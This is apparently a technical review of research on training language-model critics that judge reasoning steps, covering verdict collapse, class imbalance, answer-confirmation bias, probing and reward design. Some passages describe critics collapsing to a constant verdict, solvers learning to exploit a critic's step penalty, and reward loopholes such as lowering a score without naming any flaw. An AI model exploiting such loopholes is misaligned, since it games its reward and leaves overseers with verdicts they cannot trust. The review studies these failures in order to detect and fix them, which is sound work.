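A cleaner test would keep every example and weight the rarer label more heavily, or discard the same number of examples at random without changing the ratio of labels. The existing comparison shows that the balanced procedure works much better. Class balance is the most likely main reason, because the number of located errors rose under all three rules.

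### Identical verdicts without an imbalance

Xiong and colleagues had a second problem, which can look like a collapse in the training logs. The entropy of the critic's output fell rapidly, especially in the 7B model. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so when entropy is low, repeated samples are very similar. The critic wrote four critiques per step, and all four started reaching the same verdict. They then earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero, and performance stopped improving after about 200 training steps.

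A good critic can also produce many unanimous groups. If it gives the right verdict 95% of the time on every step, about 81% of groups of four would be unanimous by the formula of Nie and colleagues, even though the critic usually approves sound steps and rejects flawed ones. Unanimous groups are a sign of collapse only if their verdict stays the same from one step to the next.

To remedy this, Xiong and colleagues loosened GRPO's limit on large changes in a token's probability. Once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes 1 + ε, the objective gives no further credit for increasing it. With the usual ε of 0.2, a verdict with a probability of 1% gets no credit for rising above 1.2%. A verdict at 90% would reach 100% before it reached the limit, so the limit mainly restrains rare verdicts. They raised the upper ε to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. In the example run they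 plot, the critic explored more and earned more reward.

The change is modest, and like resampling, it cannot help a critic that has collapsed completely.

### Nebius: a verdict that ignored the reasoning

Nebius wanted a critic to choose among several attempts by a software agent at the same programming task. The critic read everything the agent did, wrote out its reasoning and labeled the resulting patch GOOD or BAD. The training tasks came from SWE-bench Extra, and the critic received a reward of 1 for each correct label. It quickly converged to answering "BAD" every time, "regardless of its own reasoning".

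That remark describes verdicts decoupled from the reasoning, at least where the reasoning favoured the patch. A reward for the verdict alone could produce this, since training can change the verdict in the last few tokens and leave the text before it mostly unchanged. Nebius does not count how often the reasoning and the label disagreed, so the remark is only an observation by the people who read the outputs.

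The company's prompt may have made this particular collapse easier. It tells the critic to be very strict and to answer BAD if it has any reason for doubt. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the untrained model was lenient under the same instruction. Nebius blames the surplus of failed attempts in the training data, and a second run on equal numbers of good and bad attempts did not collapse. The second run also shows the limits of balancing. The trained critic ended up with about the same trade-off between precision and recall as the model had before any training. (Precision is the share of accepted patches that work, and recall is the share of working patches that the critic accepts.)

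Nebius then made the critic stricter on purpose by changing the rewards. Let q be the critic's confidence that the patch is good. Accepting it pays more than rejecting it when

$$q > \frac{r_{TN} - r_{FP}}{(r_{TN} - r_{FP}) + (r_{TP} - r_{FN})}$$

where the four rewards are for accepting a good patch (TP), rejecting a bad one (TN), accepting a bad one (FP) and rejecting a good one (FN).

| Scheme | Good, accepted | Bad, rejected | Bad, accepted | Good, rejected | Accepting pays above |
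|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | about 0.65 |
| More precision | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |

For the last scheme, the calculation is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

Such a scheme deliberately does what the unbalanced data did by accident. With equal numbers of good and bad patches, a threshold of 0.8 means the critic should accept a patch only if the evidence is at least four times as likely for a good patch as for a bad one. The plain reward sets the same standard when 80% of the patches are bad. Under the strictest scheme, a critic that cannot tell good patches from bad earns 0.5 on average by rejecting everything and −0.25 by accepting everything. Nebius nevertheless reports critics with higher precision and lower recall, rather than another collapse. The original data may have been more lopsided than 80%, or the model may already have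 been better than guessing. The report does not establish which explanation is correct.

These schemes would have no effect in GRPO if every group contained critiques of the same patch. The strictest scheme gives rewards of 0.5 or 0 on a good patch and 1 or −1 on a bad one, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns either pair into the same advantages as 1 and 0. The schemes did change the critics, so Nebius' training must have preserved the size of the rewards somehow. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, Gupta and Joshi point out that two published corrections for noisy rewards have to be applied after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. *RL Tango* also applies its class weights after normalisation.

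More precision did not clearly make the critic more useful. Nebius let its agent attempt each of 50 problems ten times, ran each critic ten times on every attempt, and chose the attempt with the highest average score. The lenient, untrained critic and a high-precision critic chose about equally well. On at least one problem, the high-precision critic in effect collapsed to a single verdict. It gave zero to all ten attempts, including one that worked, so it had no basis for choosing among them.

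### A verdict reward that made a critic less one-sided

Xu and colleagues trained a model to write a critique after each step of its own solution. They first had it imitate about 5,000 examples with critiques written by GPT-5. After this stage, which used no reward, the model judged only 4% of its final answers to be wrong, although 27% were. The examples presumably contained many more approvals than rejections, because most steps in a typical solution are correct.

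Reinforcement learning then ran in two stages. The first rewarded right answers and good format. The second alternated every 40 steps between rewarding the answer and rewarding the verdict on that answer. The advantage from the verdict reward applied only to critique tokens.

| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward | 95.7% | 21.2% |
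| Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward | 89.8% | 42.6% |

The finished model judged 21% of its answers to be wrong, when 29% actually were. These results come from one 1.5B model trained with one random seed, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the model improved at rejecting wrong answers on all five benchmarks.

The result looks odd next to the other three. Most of the answers were right, so approving everything would have earned about 0.7, yet the verdict reward moved the critic away from blanket approval. This may be because each of the eight samples in a group contains its own solution as well as its own critiques. If all eight critiques approve but two of the answers are wrong, six samples earn 1 and two earn 0, with advantages of about +0.58 and −1.73. Training then makes approval more likely after solutions like the six and less likely after solutions like the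 two. Eight approvals of a single solution would all have earned the same reward, which provides no signal. If this explanation is right, putting different solutions in one group is a simple way to protect against getting stuck, and it would be easy to test on the collapsed critics from the other projects.

### Detecting a collapse

Overall accuracy can hide a collapse completely, because on unbalanced data it favours a constant verdict just as the reward does. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy separately on wrong solutions and on right ones. Let a be the share of wrong solutions that the critic rejects and b the share of right solutions that it accepts. Youden's index combines them:

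$$J = a + b - 1$$

A perfect critic has J = 1. A critic that rejects everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so J = 0. One that accepts everything also has J = 0. The index does not depend on how many of the solutions are wrong. Xu and colleagues' critic has a J of 0.10 after imitation, 0.17 after reinforcement learning without the verdict reward, and 0.32 after reinforcement learning with that reward.

The share of rejections is even easier to monitor, and it needs no labels. A share close to 0% or 100% is a clear warning. A share that matches the true proportion of wrong solutions is much weaker evidence that the critic works. If 80% of the solutions in a set are wrong, a critic that rejects 80% at random matches that proportion, but its J is still zero. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, the share of rejections (21%) is close to the share of wrong answers (29%), but out of every 100 answers, the critic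 approves about 17 wrong ones and catches only about 12.

Youden's index can also mislead if a researcher calculates it over a mixture of problems. On the earlier mix of easy and hard problems, the critic that goes only by how hard a problem looks has a and b of 0.8, which gives a respectable J of 0.6. But J is 0 when calculated separately for the easy problems or the hard ones. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the critic's verdicts on right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

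Collapse is hard to detect from a small sample. If a critic is 60% accurate on 50 right solutions and on 50 wrong ones, J is 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.1. J from a single batch can therefore look like a collapse when there is none, or look normal when there is one. A trend over many batches is more reliable.

Critics with different faults can also get the same overall score. Xiong and colleagues trained another version of their 7B critic to give its verdict without writing any reasoning first. It averaged 47.9 on ProcessBench, the same as the critic trained on unbalanced ratio labels. But it located 40% of the errors and accepted 62% of the sound solutions, compared with 36% and 73% for the critic trained on unbalanced labels. Only the separate accuracies show that the critic trained on unbalanced labels had drifted towards approval.

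### What a collapsed critic does to a solver

The index matters for more than diagnosis if the critic's verdicts reward a solver. Suppose the solver earns 1 when the critic accepts its solution and 0 otherwise. A right solution then earns b on average and a wrong one earns 1 − a. The difference is

$$b - (1 - a) = J$$

With J = 0, a right solution gets no more reward than a wrong one. If the critic always gives the same verdict, every solution gets the same reward and GRPO has no signal. If the critic gives random verdicts, the rewards vary independently of quality, so the solver receives only noise. With a negative J, training would favour wrong solutions.

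Gupta and Joshi review experiments that fit this account. Lv flipped the reward on a share of the questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, it learned nothing. A poor critic can therefore be far more useful than a collapsed one. But Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed with only 30% flipped. A critic's mistakes are rarely random like these flips, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that mistakes a solver can learn to trigger do much more damage.

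A partial drift toward approval seems to hurt the solver somewhat more than an equally uninformative drift toward rejection. In Rad's code-writing experiments at J = 0.3, a solver scored 14.6 when the errors were mostly acceptances of bad programs and 16.0 when they were mostly rejections of good ones, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

In *RL Tango*, a collapsed critic could still train the solver to change how many steps it writes. The penalty for a rejected step shrinks as the number of steps grows. If the critic rejected every step, a four-step solution would receive −0.25 per step and a ten-step solution −0.1. Normalised over the 14 steps, these become about −1.58 and +0.63. The method then sums the values of all the remaining steps, so at the first token the short solution has an advantage of −6.3 and the long one +6.3. The solver would therefore learn to write more steps, or fewer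 if the critic approved every step.

Two parts of the design limit the harm. The solver also earns a reward for correct final answers, and the weight on the critic's step rewards starts at 0.1 under GRPO and decays to 0.001. *RL Tango* tests training with an inaccurate critic, frozen before it had learned its task, on a toy problem of joining the last letters of words. The solver made no progress for its first 20 steps. It began to improve as the weight shifted to the final answers but still finished behind the baseline.

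## Controlled tests for re-solving instead of checking steps

A critic whose verdicts vary sensibly from one solution to the next may still be re-solving the problem instead of checking the steps. Testing it on flawed solutions with correct answers can reveal this. Sun and colleagues made 1,001 such solutions by introducing flaws into sound ones without changing their answers, then had models and people grade them.

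### Flawed solutions with right answers

The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench. A sound solution to the pencil problem goes from 120 pencils and 72 pens to 192 items, and then to 152 after the handout. The four kinds of damage would change it like this:

| Flaw | Solutions in the test | The pencil solution with this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | The question no longer gives the number of boxes of pens, but the solution still uses 6. |
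| Shuffled steps | 259 | The solution subtracts 40 from 192 before it has worked out the 192. |
| Missing step | 228 | The solution jumps from 120 pencils to 192 items. |
| Circular reasoning | 256 | The solution declares that 152 items remain because 152 is the number that fits. |

Two control sets of 861 solutions each show whether a model can grade at all. One has sound reasoning and right answers, the other flawed reasoning and wrong answers. The graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points, using a rubric and six graded examples. Sun and colleagues count a grade as correct if a sound solution gets 3 points or a flawed one gets fewer. A critic that misses the real flaw but deducts a point for an invented error therefore still gets credit.

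Nine reasoning models took the test. Each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. They did much worse on the flawed solutions with right answers:

| Model | Flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

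GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (The paper's abstract gives 52% as the low end for frontier models. That is GPT-5's score, and it leaves out the older o1.)

For comparison, 195 American adults each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems, accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions, rejected 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. That last rate is about 6 points below their solving rate, while the largest such gap for a model was 73 points.

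The comparison somewhat favors the people. They graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded solutions to harder MATH problems and did worse on those. The people also found fault with 17% of the sound solutions, and a grader who often finds fault will catch some flaws by luck. On Youden's index, which allows for this, the people scored 0.58, better than weaker models such as GPT-5 (0.42 to 0.48) but clearly worse than the best model, Claude Fable 5 (0.74 to 0.80).

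### How much re-solving could explain

These models solve nearly all the problems, so re-solving alone would catch at most about 5% of the flaws. Even o1 caught 25%, so none of the nine relied on re-solving alone. If the models re-solved in some cases and checked perfectly in all the others, o1 would have to re-solve about 79% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 about 18%, to miss as many flaws as they did. These are rough upper limits, since a critic can also miss a flaw while checking.

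The models caught most of the solutions with circular reasoning, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps. A critic that only compares answers should do equally badly on all three flaws, because the answer is right in each case. When steps are shuffled or missing, every remaining line can still be true, so a critic that checked the arithmetic line by line and never solved the whole problem might also accept those solutions.

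The circular solutions may also have been easy to catch because a critic could mark them down for their style alone. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them under instructions to sound academic and avoid arithmetic, and one uses a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to establish how many toy trucks a boy has.

Missing premises are a different case because re-solving should help a critic detect them. The pencil problem can't be solved without knowing how many boxes of pens there are. A critic that tries to solve it should find that this number is missing, unless it takes the 6 from the solution it is checking. Accepting such a solution therefore suggests that the critic relies too much on the solution, rather than that it solves the problem itself and compares answers.

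Some of the misses are also disputable. The grading instructions include a shuffled solution that gets only 1 point, but for missing steps the rubric has only a general mention of "logical leaps", and the people were close to chance on these as well. A reasonable teacher might accept the jump from 120 to 192 on such an easy problem. GPT-5.4 similarly gave full marks to a shuffled solution, noting that the order was not ideal but finding no real logical flaw.

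### Classifying the critics' reasoning

Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to an "answer confirmation bias", meaning that a model tends to approve reasoning because the final answer is right. They looked for this bias in three ways, starting with the written reasoning.

Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read each critic's reasoning, or a summary where the developer releases only that. It labelled each text as independent solving, where the critic works out the answer first and then compares it with the solution's, or step tracing, where the critic goes through the solution line by line. It also noted whether the critic missed the flaw, noticed it but explained it away, or penalised it. It labelled a substantial share of the critiques of flawed solutions as independent solving, and a smaller share of the critiques of sound ones.

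These labels are noisy. The researchers classified 100 critiques themselves and agreed with the annotator on the method in 73 cases. They counted 38 cases of independent solving, while the annotator counted 47. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.45, usually considered moderate.

A bigger problem is that the annotator's instructions define independent solving as getting the answer first and then glossing over the solution's steps, which makes carelessness part of the category. A critic that solved the problem first and then checked every step carefully would fit neither class.

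The published examples also show critics failing when they check the steps instead of re-solving. In one problem, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that the stops are 25 miles apart without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 went through the solution step by step and noticed the gap, but reasoned that the student must have used the 15 miles internally and gave full marks. GPT-6 Astra also traced the steps of the circular solution about the toy trucks, but approved it after crediting it with an equation it does not contain.

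In both cases the critic filled in the missing reasoning itself and then treated it as part of the solution. This probably describes many of the misses more accurately than solve-and-compare does. It would also be harder to train away, because reading any solution involves filling in gaps.

### Probing the critics' activations

The other two methods need access to a model's internals, so Sun and colleagues used four open-weight models: GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. They first confirmed that these models have the same weakness.

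A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activations. Here it had to predict whether a solution's reasoning was sound, using the activations at the solution's last token, before the critic had written anything. The researchers sorted the solutions into three groups:

- sound solutions that the critic accepted
- flawed solutions that it rejected
- flawed solutions that it accepted, which are the ones that fooled it

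The researchers trained the probe on the first two groups. In GPT-oss-20B, it was about 89% accurate on new examples from those groups, but less than 50% accurate on the solutions that had fooled the critic. The researchers conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of flawed reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the probe predicts the critic's verdict. It could do well in training that way, because the verdict agrees with the truth in both training groups. Such a probe would classify the fooling solutions as sound, since the critic is about to accept them.

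In a second experiment, the researchers applied probes at ten points during the critic's reasoning. For the fooling solutions, the estimated probability of sound reasoning began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The same explanation fits this result, because a probe that had learned to predict the verdict would also show this rise.

Training a probe on all three groups avoids this problem, because the verdict is then no longer a perfect guide to the truth. For GPT-oss-20B, this probe was still close to chance on the fooling solutions overall. But the average hides a large difference between kinds of flaw:

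| Flaw | Flaws caught by GPT-oss-20B | Flaws recognised by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |

The model accepted 77% of the shuffled solutions. Even if the probe recognised every shuffled solution that the model rejected, it must also have recognised at least 79% of those that the model accepted. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not use in its verdict. The probe may have detected only that the lines were out of order, but a model that registers the disorder and still accepts the solution is being lenient, not simply skipping the steps. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model, which suggests that the model did overlook them.

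### Swapping the answer inside the model

The third method tests cause and effect. The researchers took solutions that had fooled the critic and copied each one with the answer changed by 1, for example from 152 to 153. They ran the critic on the copy and saved its activations at the answer's position. Then they ran the critic on the original solution, replacing its activations at that position with the saved ones. The reasoning lines stayed the same, but the critic now processed the answer as if it were wrong.

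The table gives the share of acceptances that turned into rejections:

| Model | Wrong answer written in the text | Activations swapped in all layers | Activations swapped in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

This shows that the right answer was one cause of the acceptances, but not that it hid the original flaw, because the swap adds a new error. If the last step gives 152 and the answer line gives 153, a critic that checks every line has good reason to object, even if it never solves the problem. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B approved empty reasoning about an algebra problem, then rejected the solution after the swap because of a wrong coefficient in the answer, which was the new error. Counting the critiques that name the original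 flaw after the swap would show how often the right answer had been hiding it.

The unchanged verdicts are evidence against solve-and-compare. Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of these solutions when the text contained a wrong answer. A critic that had solved the problem correctly and compared answers would have rejected them. The critic had already accepted these solutions once, so they over-represent its most lenient judgements, and the right number may still appear elsewhere in the solution. Even so, many of the acceptances cannot have come from a careful comparison of answers.

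None of these experiments varied how the models were trained. Sun and colleagues suspect that rewards for right answers cause the bias, but they tested general reasoning models, and only at one point in their development. To find out whether a verdict reward teaches re-solving, someone would need to test the same critic on these solutions before and after training with that reward. They would need to compare Youden's index, because a critic can catch more flaws merely by becoming stricter.

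### Judges that score each step

Sun and colleagues also tested four models built for judging. Two of them, the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, are process reward models, which give each step a probability of being correct. The researchers treated a probability below 0.5 on any step as a verdict that the solution was flawed. GenPRM-7B writes a check of each paragraph, and Jev grades the solution as a whole. The four models caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers.

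The smaller Qwen model caught more of the flawed solutions than any other model. It recognised 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step, and it accepted 79.3% of the sound ones. That gives a Youden's index of 0.47, about the same as GPT-5's.

The Qwen models write nothing before they score a step, and they score the early steps before they reach the final answer. They still overlook missing steps much as the reasoning models do, so a critic can make this error without re-solving the problem.

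The training labels may be part of the cause. A strong model that continues from "120 pencils, so 192 items" will easily reach 152, so a label based on sampled continuations marks the jump as good. The critic then learns to accept gaps that another model could fill. The researchers conjecture this, and also that critics give too little weight to earlier steps when scoring a new one.

### Step accuracy without step labels

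The main evidence that a verdict reward can teach real checking comes from *RL Tango*, which trained its critic without step labels. To test whether the critic still got better at judging single steps, the researchers used a toy problem, joining the last letters of words. The solver takes one word per step, and a program can work out the right result of every step. During training, the critic's F1 score for single steps rose together with its score for final verdicts on unseen problems. When the solver was frozen, the critic's progress soon levelled off.

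So a verdict reward can improve step accuracy, but the toy problem cannot show whether the critic is checking steps or re-solving the problem. Step 3 depends only on the third word, so a critic that solves the whole problem gets the right result for every step and only has to compare its results with the solution line by line. On harder problems, a solution may take a different route from the critic's, and then their lines no longer match.

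The critic's average of 43.9 on ProcessBench is better evidence, because that test requires the exact position of the first error. Suppose a critic re-solves every problem, accepts all the sound solutions and picks a step at random in the others. If it hits the right step one time in seven, its score is

$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{7} \times 1}{\frac{1}{7} + 1} = 0.25$$

or 25 on the scale from 0 to 100. The trained critic does much better than that, so it has some ability to locate errors. How much of this came from the reward is less clear. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the model that the critic started from, scores 32.6 without any such training. The format reward may also have helped.

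Xiong and colleagues reached 61.9 on the same test with step labels from sampled continuations. They take the difference of 18 points as a strong sign that step labels teach more than outcome labels do. This is plausible, but the two projects differ in almost everything else as well:

| | *RL Tango* | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned and then taught to divide its solutions into steps |
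| Training problems | 455,000 | 40,000 |
| What the critic reads | the whole solution | the earlier steps and one new step |
| Solver during training | keeps improving | fixed |
| Updates to the critic | about 110 to 140, going by the training schedule | 800 |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 |

The choice of labelling rule alone changes Xiong and colleagues' scores by up to 8 points, nearly half the difference between the two projects. Plain classifiers they trained on the same step labels, without written reasoning or reinforcement learning, scored only 35.7 to 39.7, lower than the critic that had no step labels. A fair comparison would train the same model twice on the same solutions and change only the labels.

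### When re-solving is a legitimate check

Re-solving is good enough when a critic only has to judge final answers, for example when it chooses among many solutions and nobody reads its reasons. A critic that solves the problem first can also compare the solution with its own, which may make it harder to mislead with confident wording.

Re-solving a whole problem is also different from re-deriving one step. To check "6 × 12 = 62", a critic has to work out 6 × 12, and can then correct the step to 72. Working out that the answer to the whole problem is 152 doesn't show how to correct that step. The division between independent solving and step tracing blurs this difference, because careful tracing involves solving many individual steps.

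A critic can also work backwards from the answer. If 142 items are left, there were 182 before the handout. Taking away 120 pencils leaves 62 pens, or a little over 10 in each of the 6 boxes, but each box should hold 12. The mismatch suggests that the error is in the pen count.

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) train a critic to play two roles. The forward role checks whether each step follows from the ones before, while the backward role starts from the conclusion and checks it against the conditions of the problem. Both can run Python code. The critic starts from Qwen3-4B, learns first by imitating examples of such checks, and then trains with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

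On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, this critic chose a solution with the right final answer from 128 candidates per problem 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Qwen3-4B without the training. The test counts only final answers, so it can't show whether the critic has become better at judging steps. If the backward check looked only at the answer, it would also approve a solution that reaches 152 through two errors that cancel out.

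There is some evidence that models can find errors in work they could not do correctly themselves. *Hard2Verify* had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge the steps of their own solutions to olympiad problems. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same figure for both, so it can do better only if the real errors it catches outnumber the sound steps it rejects. This is a weak test, but a model that only repeated its first attempt would have trouble passing it.

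### Solutions that look familiar

Re-solving is least reliable when the critic makes the same mistakes as the solver. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, models that were better at solving problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from a model of the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

Shared mistakes would explain this, since a critic that re-solves the problem and repeats the solver's error gets the same wrong answer and accepts it. The critic might also favour text that resembles its own writing, without solving anything. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the critic solve each problem independently. If most of the wrong solutions it accepts contain errors it also makes itself, re-solving is the more likely cause. Either way, pairing a solver with a critic from another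 model family is a sensible precaution, and this combination brought the largest gains in the study.

A smaller experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that style can matter too. Gemini 3 Flash had written the control solutions with wrong answers, so its style might have given them away. The researchers had it write 240 new ones that imitated the style of the sound solutions, and tested five models on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro still caught nearly all of the errors. The researchers describe the results as near the ceiling, which is fair for most of the models. But Claude Opus 4.7 caught 88.8%, down from 97.4% on the original set, so it missed about four times as many errors as before. Some of this drop could be due to the choice of problems.

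### Remedies

The easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. Sun and colleagues gave the open-weight models a strict prompt that told them to reject any solution with logical gaps, even if its final answer was right. The models still did much worse on these flawed solutions than on sound ones. A prompt could also forbid the critic to solve the problem, but that would be hard to enforce, since a model can work out an easy answer without writing it down. The ban would also be a bad idea if it stopped the critic from re-deriving single steps.

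Asking for a judgement on every step seems more useful, at least for strong models. In *Hard2Verify*, critics either named the first wrong step directly or labelled every step, with the first one labelled wrong counting as their answer. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6.

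Developers can also hide the later steps of the solution from the critic. The critic of Xiong and colleagues reads only the problem, the earlier steps and the step it is judging, so it has no final answer to compare with until the last step. This requires a separate critique for each step, or about seven for each solution from their 7B solver. Hiding the later steps probably makes re-solving less useful, but it probably won't solve the whole problem. The Qwen process reward models also score each step without seeing the later ones, and they still overlook missing steps.

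Another test uses problems that have no short answer to compare. About 78.5% of the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* are for open-ended problems, mostly from recent olympiads. Many critics do far worse on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score falls from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker critics approve nearly every step. If they had been relying on comparing answers, they did not switch to checking steps when there was no short answer to compare.

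The drop could also come from the harder problems, the stronger models that wrote the solutions, or the stricter standard, which counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake or lacks proper support. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. The models were lenient in the same way about missing steps in easy problems. A cleaner test would compare a critic's accuracy on the 157 solutions to open-ended problems with its accuracy on the other 43, after matching the two groups for difficulty.

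For training, the most direct remedy is to include flawed solutions with right answers and label them as incorrect. The earlier calculation gave a critic that re-solves an average reward of 0.94 on balanced data. Suppose such solutions replace a fifth of the training data. The critic rejects only 10% of them, so its average reward becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.77$$

A critic that finds the flaws loses nothing, so checking the steps now earns more than re-solving.

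Developers can easily plant such flaws by shuffling or deleting steps, which requires no model, but someone must check that the result is flawed. The critic may learn to recognise how the flaws were planted. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that models naturally make, which is why *Hard2Verify* avoids them. It would help to plant flaws in several ways and to test the critic on a kind of flaw that was not in its training data.

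Natural examples are better but take more work to collect. People have to find them because automatic labels often miss these flaws. Human step labels are probably most useful for solutions that reach the right answer to a hard problem. ProcessBench's annotators found errors in about half of those. On most solutions with wrong answers, the outcome label already gives the right verdict, and a human label adds only the position of the error.

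## Expert review of critiques that report invented errors

A critic that does check the steps can still report a flaw that the solution does not contain, and someone has to compare the critique with the solution to notice. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors do this for CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic of computer code. The contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of that code on whether they caught the hidden bug, whether they contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how good they were overall. CriticGPT's training reward was a prediction of the overall ratings, so it came from human preferences about critiques and not from outcome labels. Critiques that made more claims still caught more bugs but also invented more. A search procedure let the researchers choose between longer and shorter critiques, though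 they did not know which balance was best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working without it. The researchers described the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs after training as "still quite high".

### Paying for the quality of the critique

Shao and colleagues tackled the same fault in a critic of mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write and refine proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap. The critic lists the problems it finds and gives its own score. As in the earlier calculation, its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts'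 score. This reward still depends only on the verdict, although the experts' scores are much better labels than those based on final answers. On a flawed proof, the critic can therefore make any complaint and still earn full reward if its score is right. Inventing a flaw in a sound proof is riskier, since a critic that lowers its score to match the flaw loses reward.

The experts therefore graded critiques as well as proofs. They used a rubric to check whether each critique described the proof accurately, whether the flaws it reported existed, whether it explained them correctly, and whether the score it gave the proof fit those flaws. A critique gets 0 if it reports flaws but none are valid, and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are valid, or if it reports none, it gets 1, but this drops to 0.5 if it contains inaccurate statements or gives the proof a score that does not fit.

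The rubric does not penalise missed errors, so a critique that calls a badly flawed proof perfect gets 1 for quality, and only the score reward penalises it. This makes grading much easier, because the grader checks only the reported flaws and does not have to search the proof for others.

Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks critiques. It writes an analysis of a critique and then predicts the experts' grade, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between the predicted and actual grades. The meta-verifier is therefore also trained with a verdict reward, and could in principle invent objections to a critique while predicting the right grade. It could also collapse into always answering 1. It would then receive an average reward equal to the experts' average grade, which would be high if most critiques were good. Shao and colleagues do not report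 how common each grade was or how accurate the meta-verifier became.

The critic's new reward multiplies three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The format term is 1 if the critique contains the required phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise. The last term is the meta-verifier's grade.

Take an invented example. A proof claims that the first n odd numbers add up to n². It assumes this for n, adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, and gets n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². It never checks the case n = 1, so the experts score it 0.5. A false complaint would be that the proof doesn't say where 2n + 1 comes from, when it calls this the next odd number. If the meta-verifier applies the rubric correctly, four possible critiques earn the following:

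| Reported flaws | Critic's score | Score reward | Critique grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing case n = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| missing case and false complaint | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| false complaint only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose these four critiques form one GRPO group. Under the score reward, the three critiques with the right score each get an advantage of +0.58, including the one that reports only the false complaint. Under the new reward, the critique that reports only the real flaw gets +1.41 and the one that reports only the false complaint gets −1.41. The other two get zero, so in this group the reward doesn't discourage adding a false complaint to a real one.

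The new reward also changes what a critic should do when it is unsure. Suppose a proof seems to deserve 0.5 and the critic has one possible objection, which is valid with probability q. If the proof does deserve 0.5, reporting the objection earns q on average, while approving the proof earns 0.5. The critic should therefore report the objection only if q is above 0.5. Under the score reward alone, it should report the objection however doubtful it is.

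The rubric still leaves a loophole. A critic that correctly gives a flawed proof a low score but reports no flaw receives 0.5, half the full reward, even though its critique does not support its score. A critic that invents a flaw receives nothing. A critic that detects a problem but cannot locate it would therefore get the most reward by lowering the score and reporting no flaw. The paper does not report how often the trained critic does this, though it would be easy to count.

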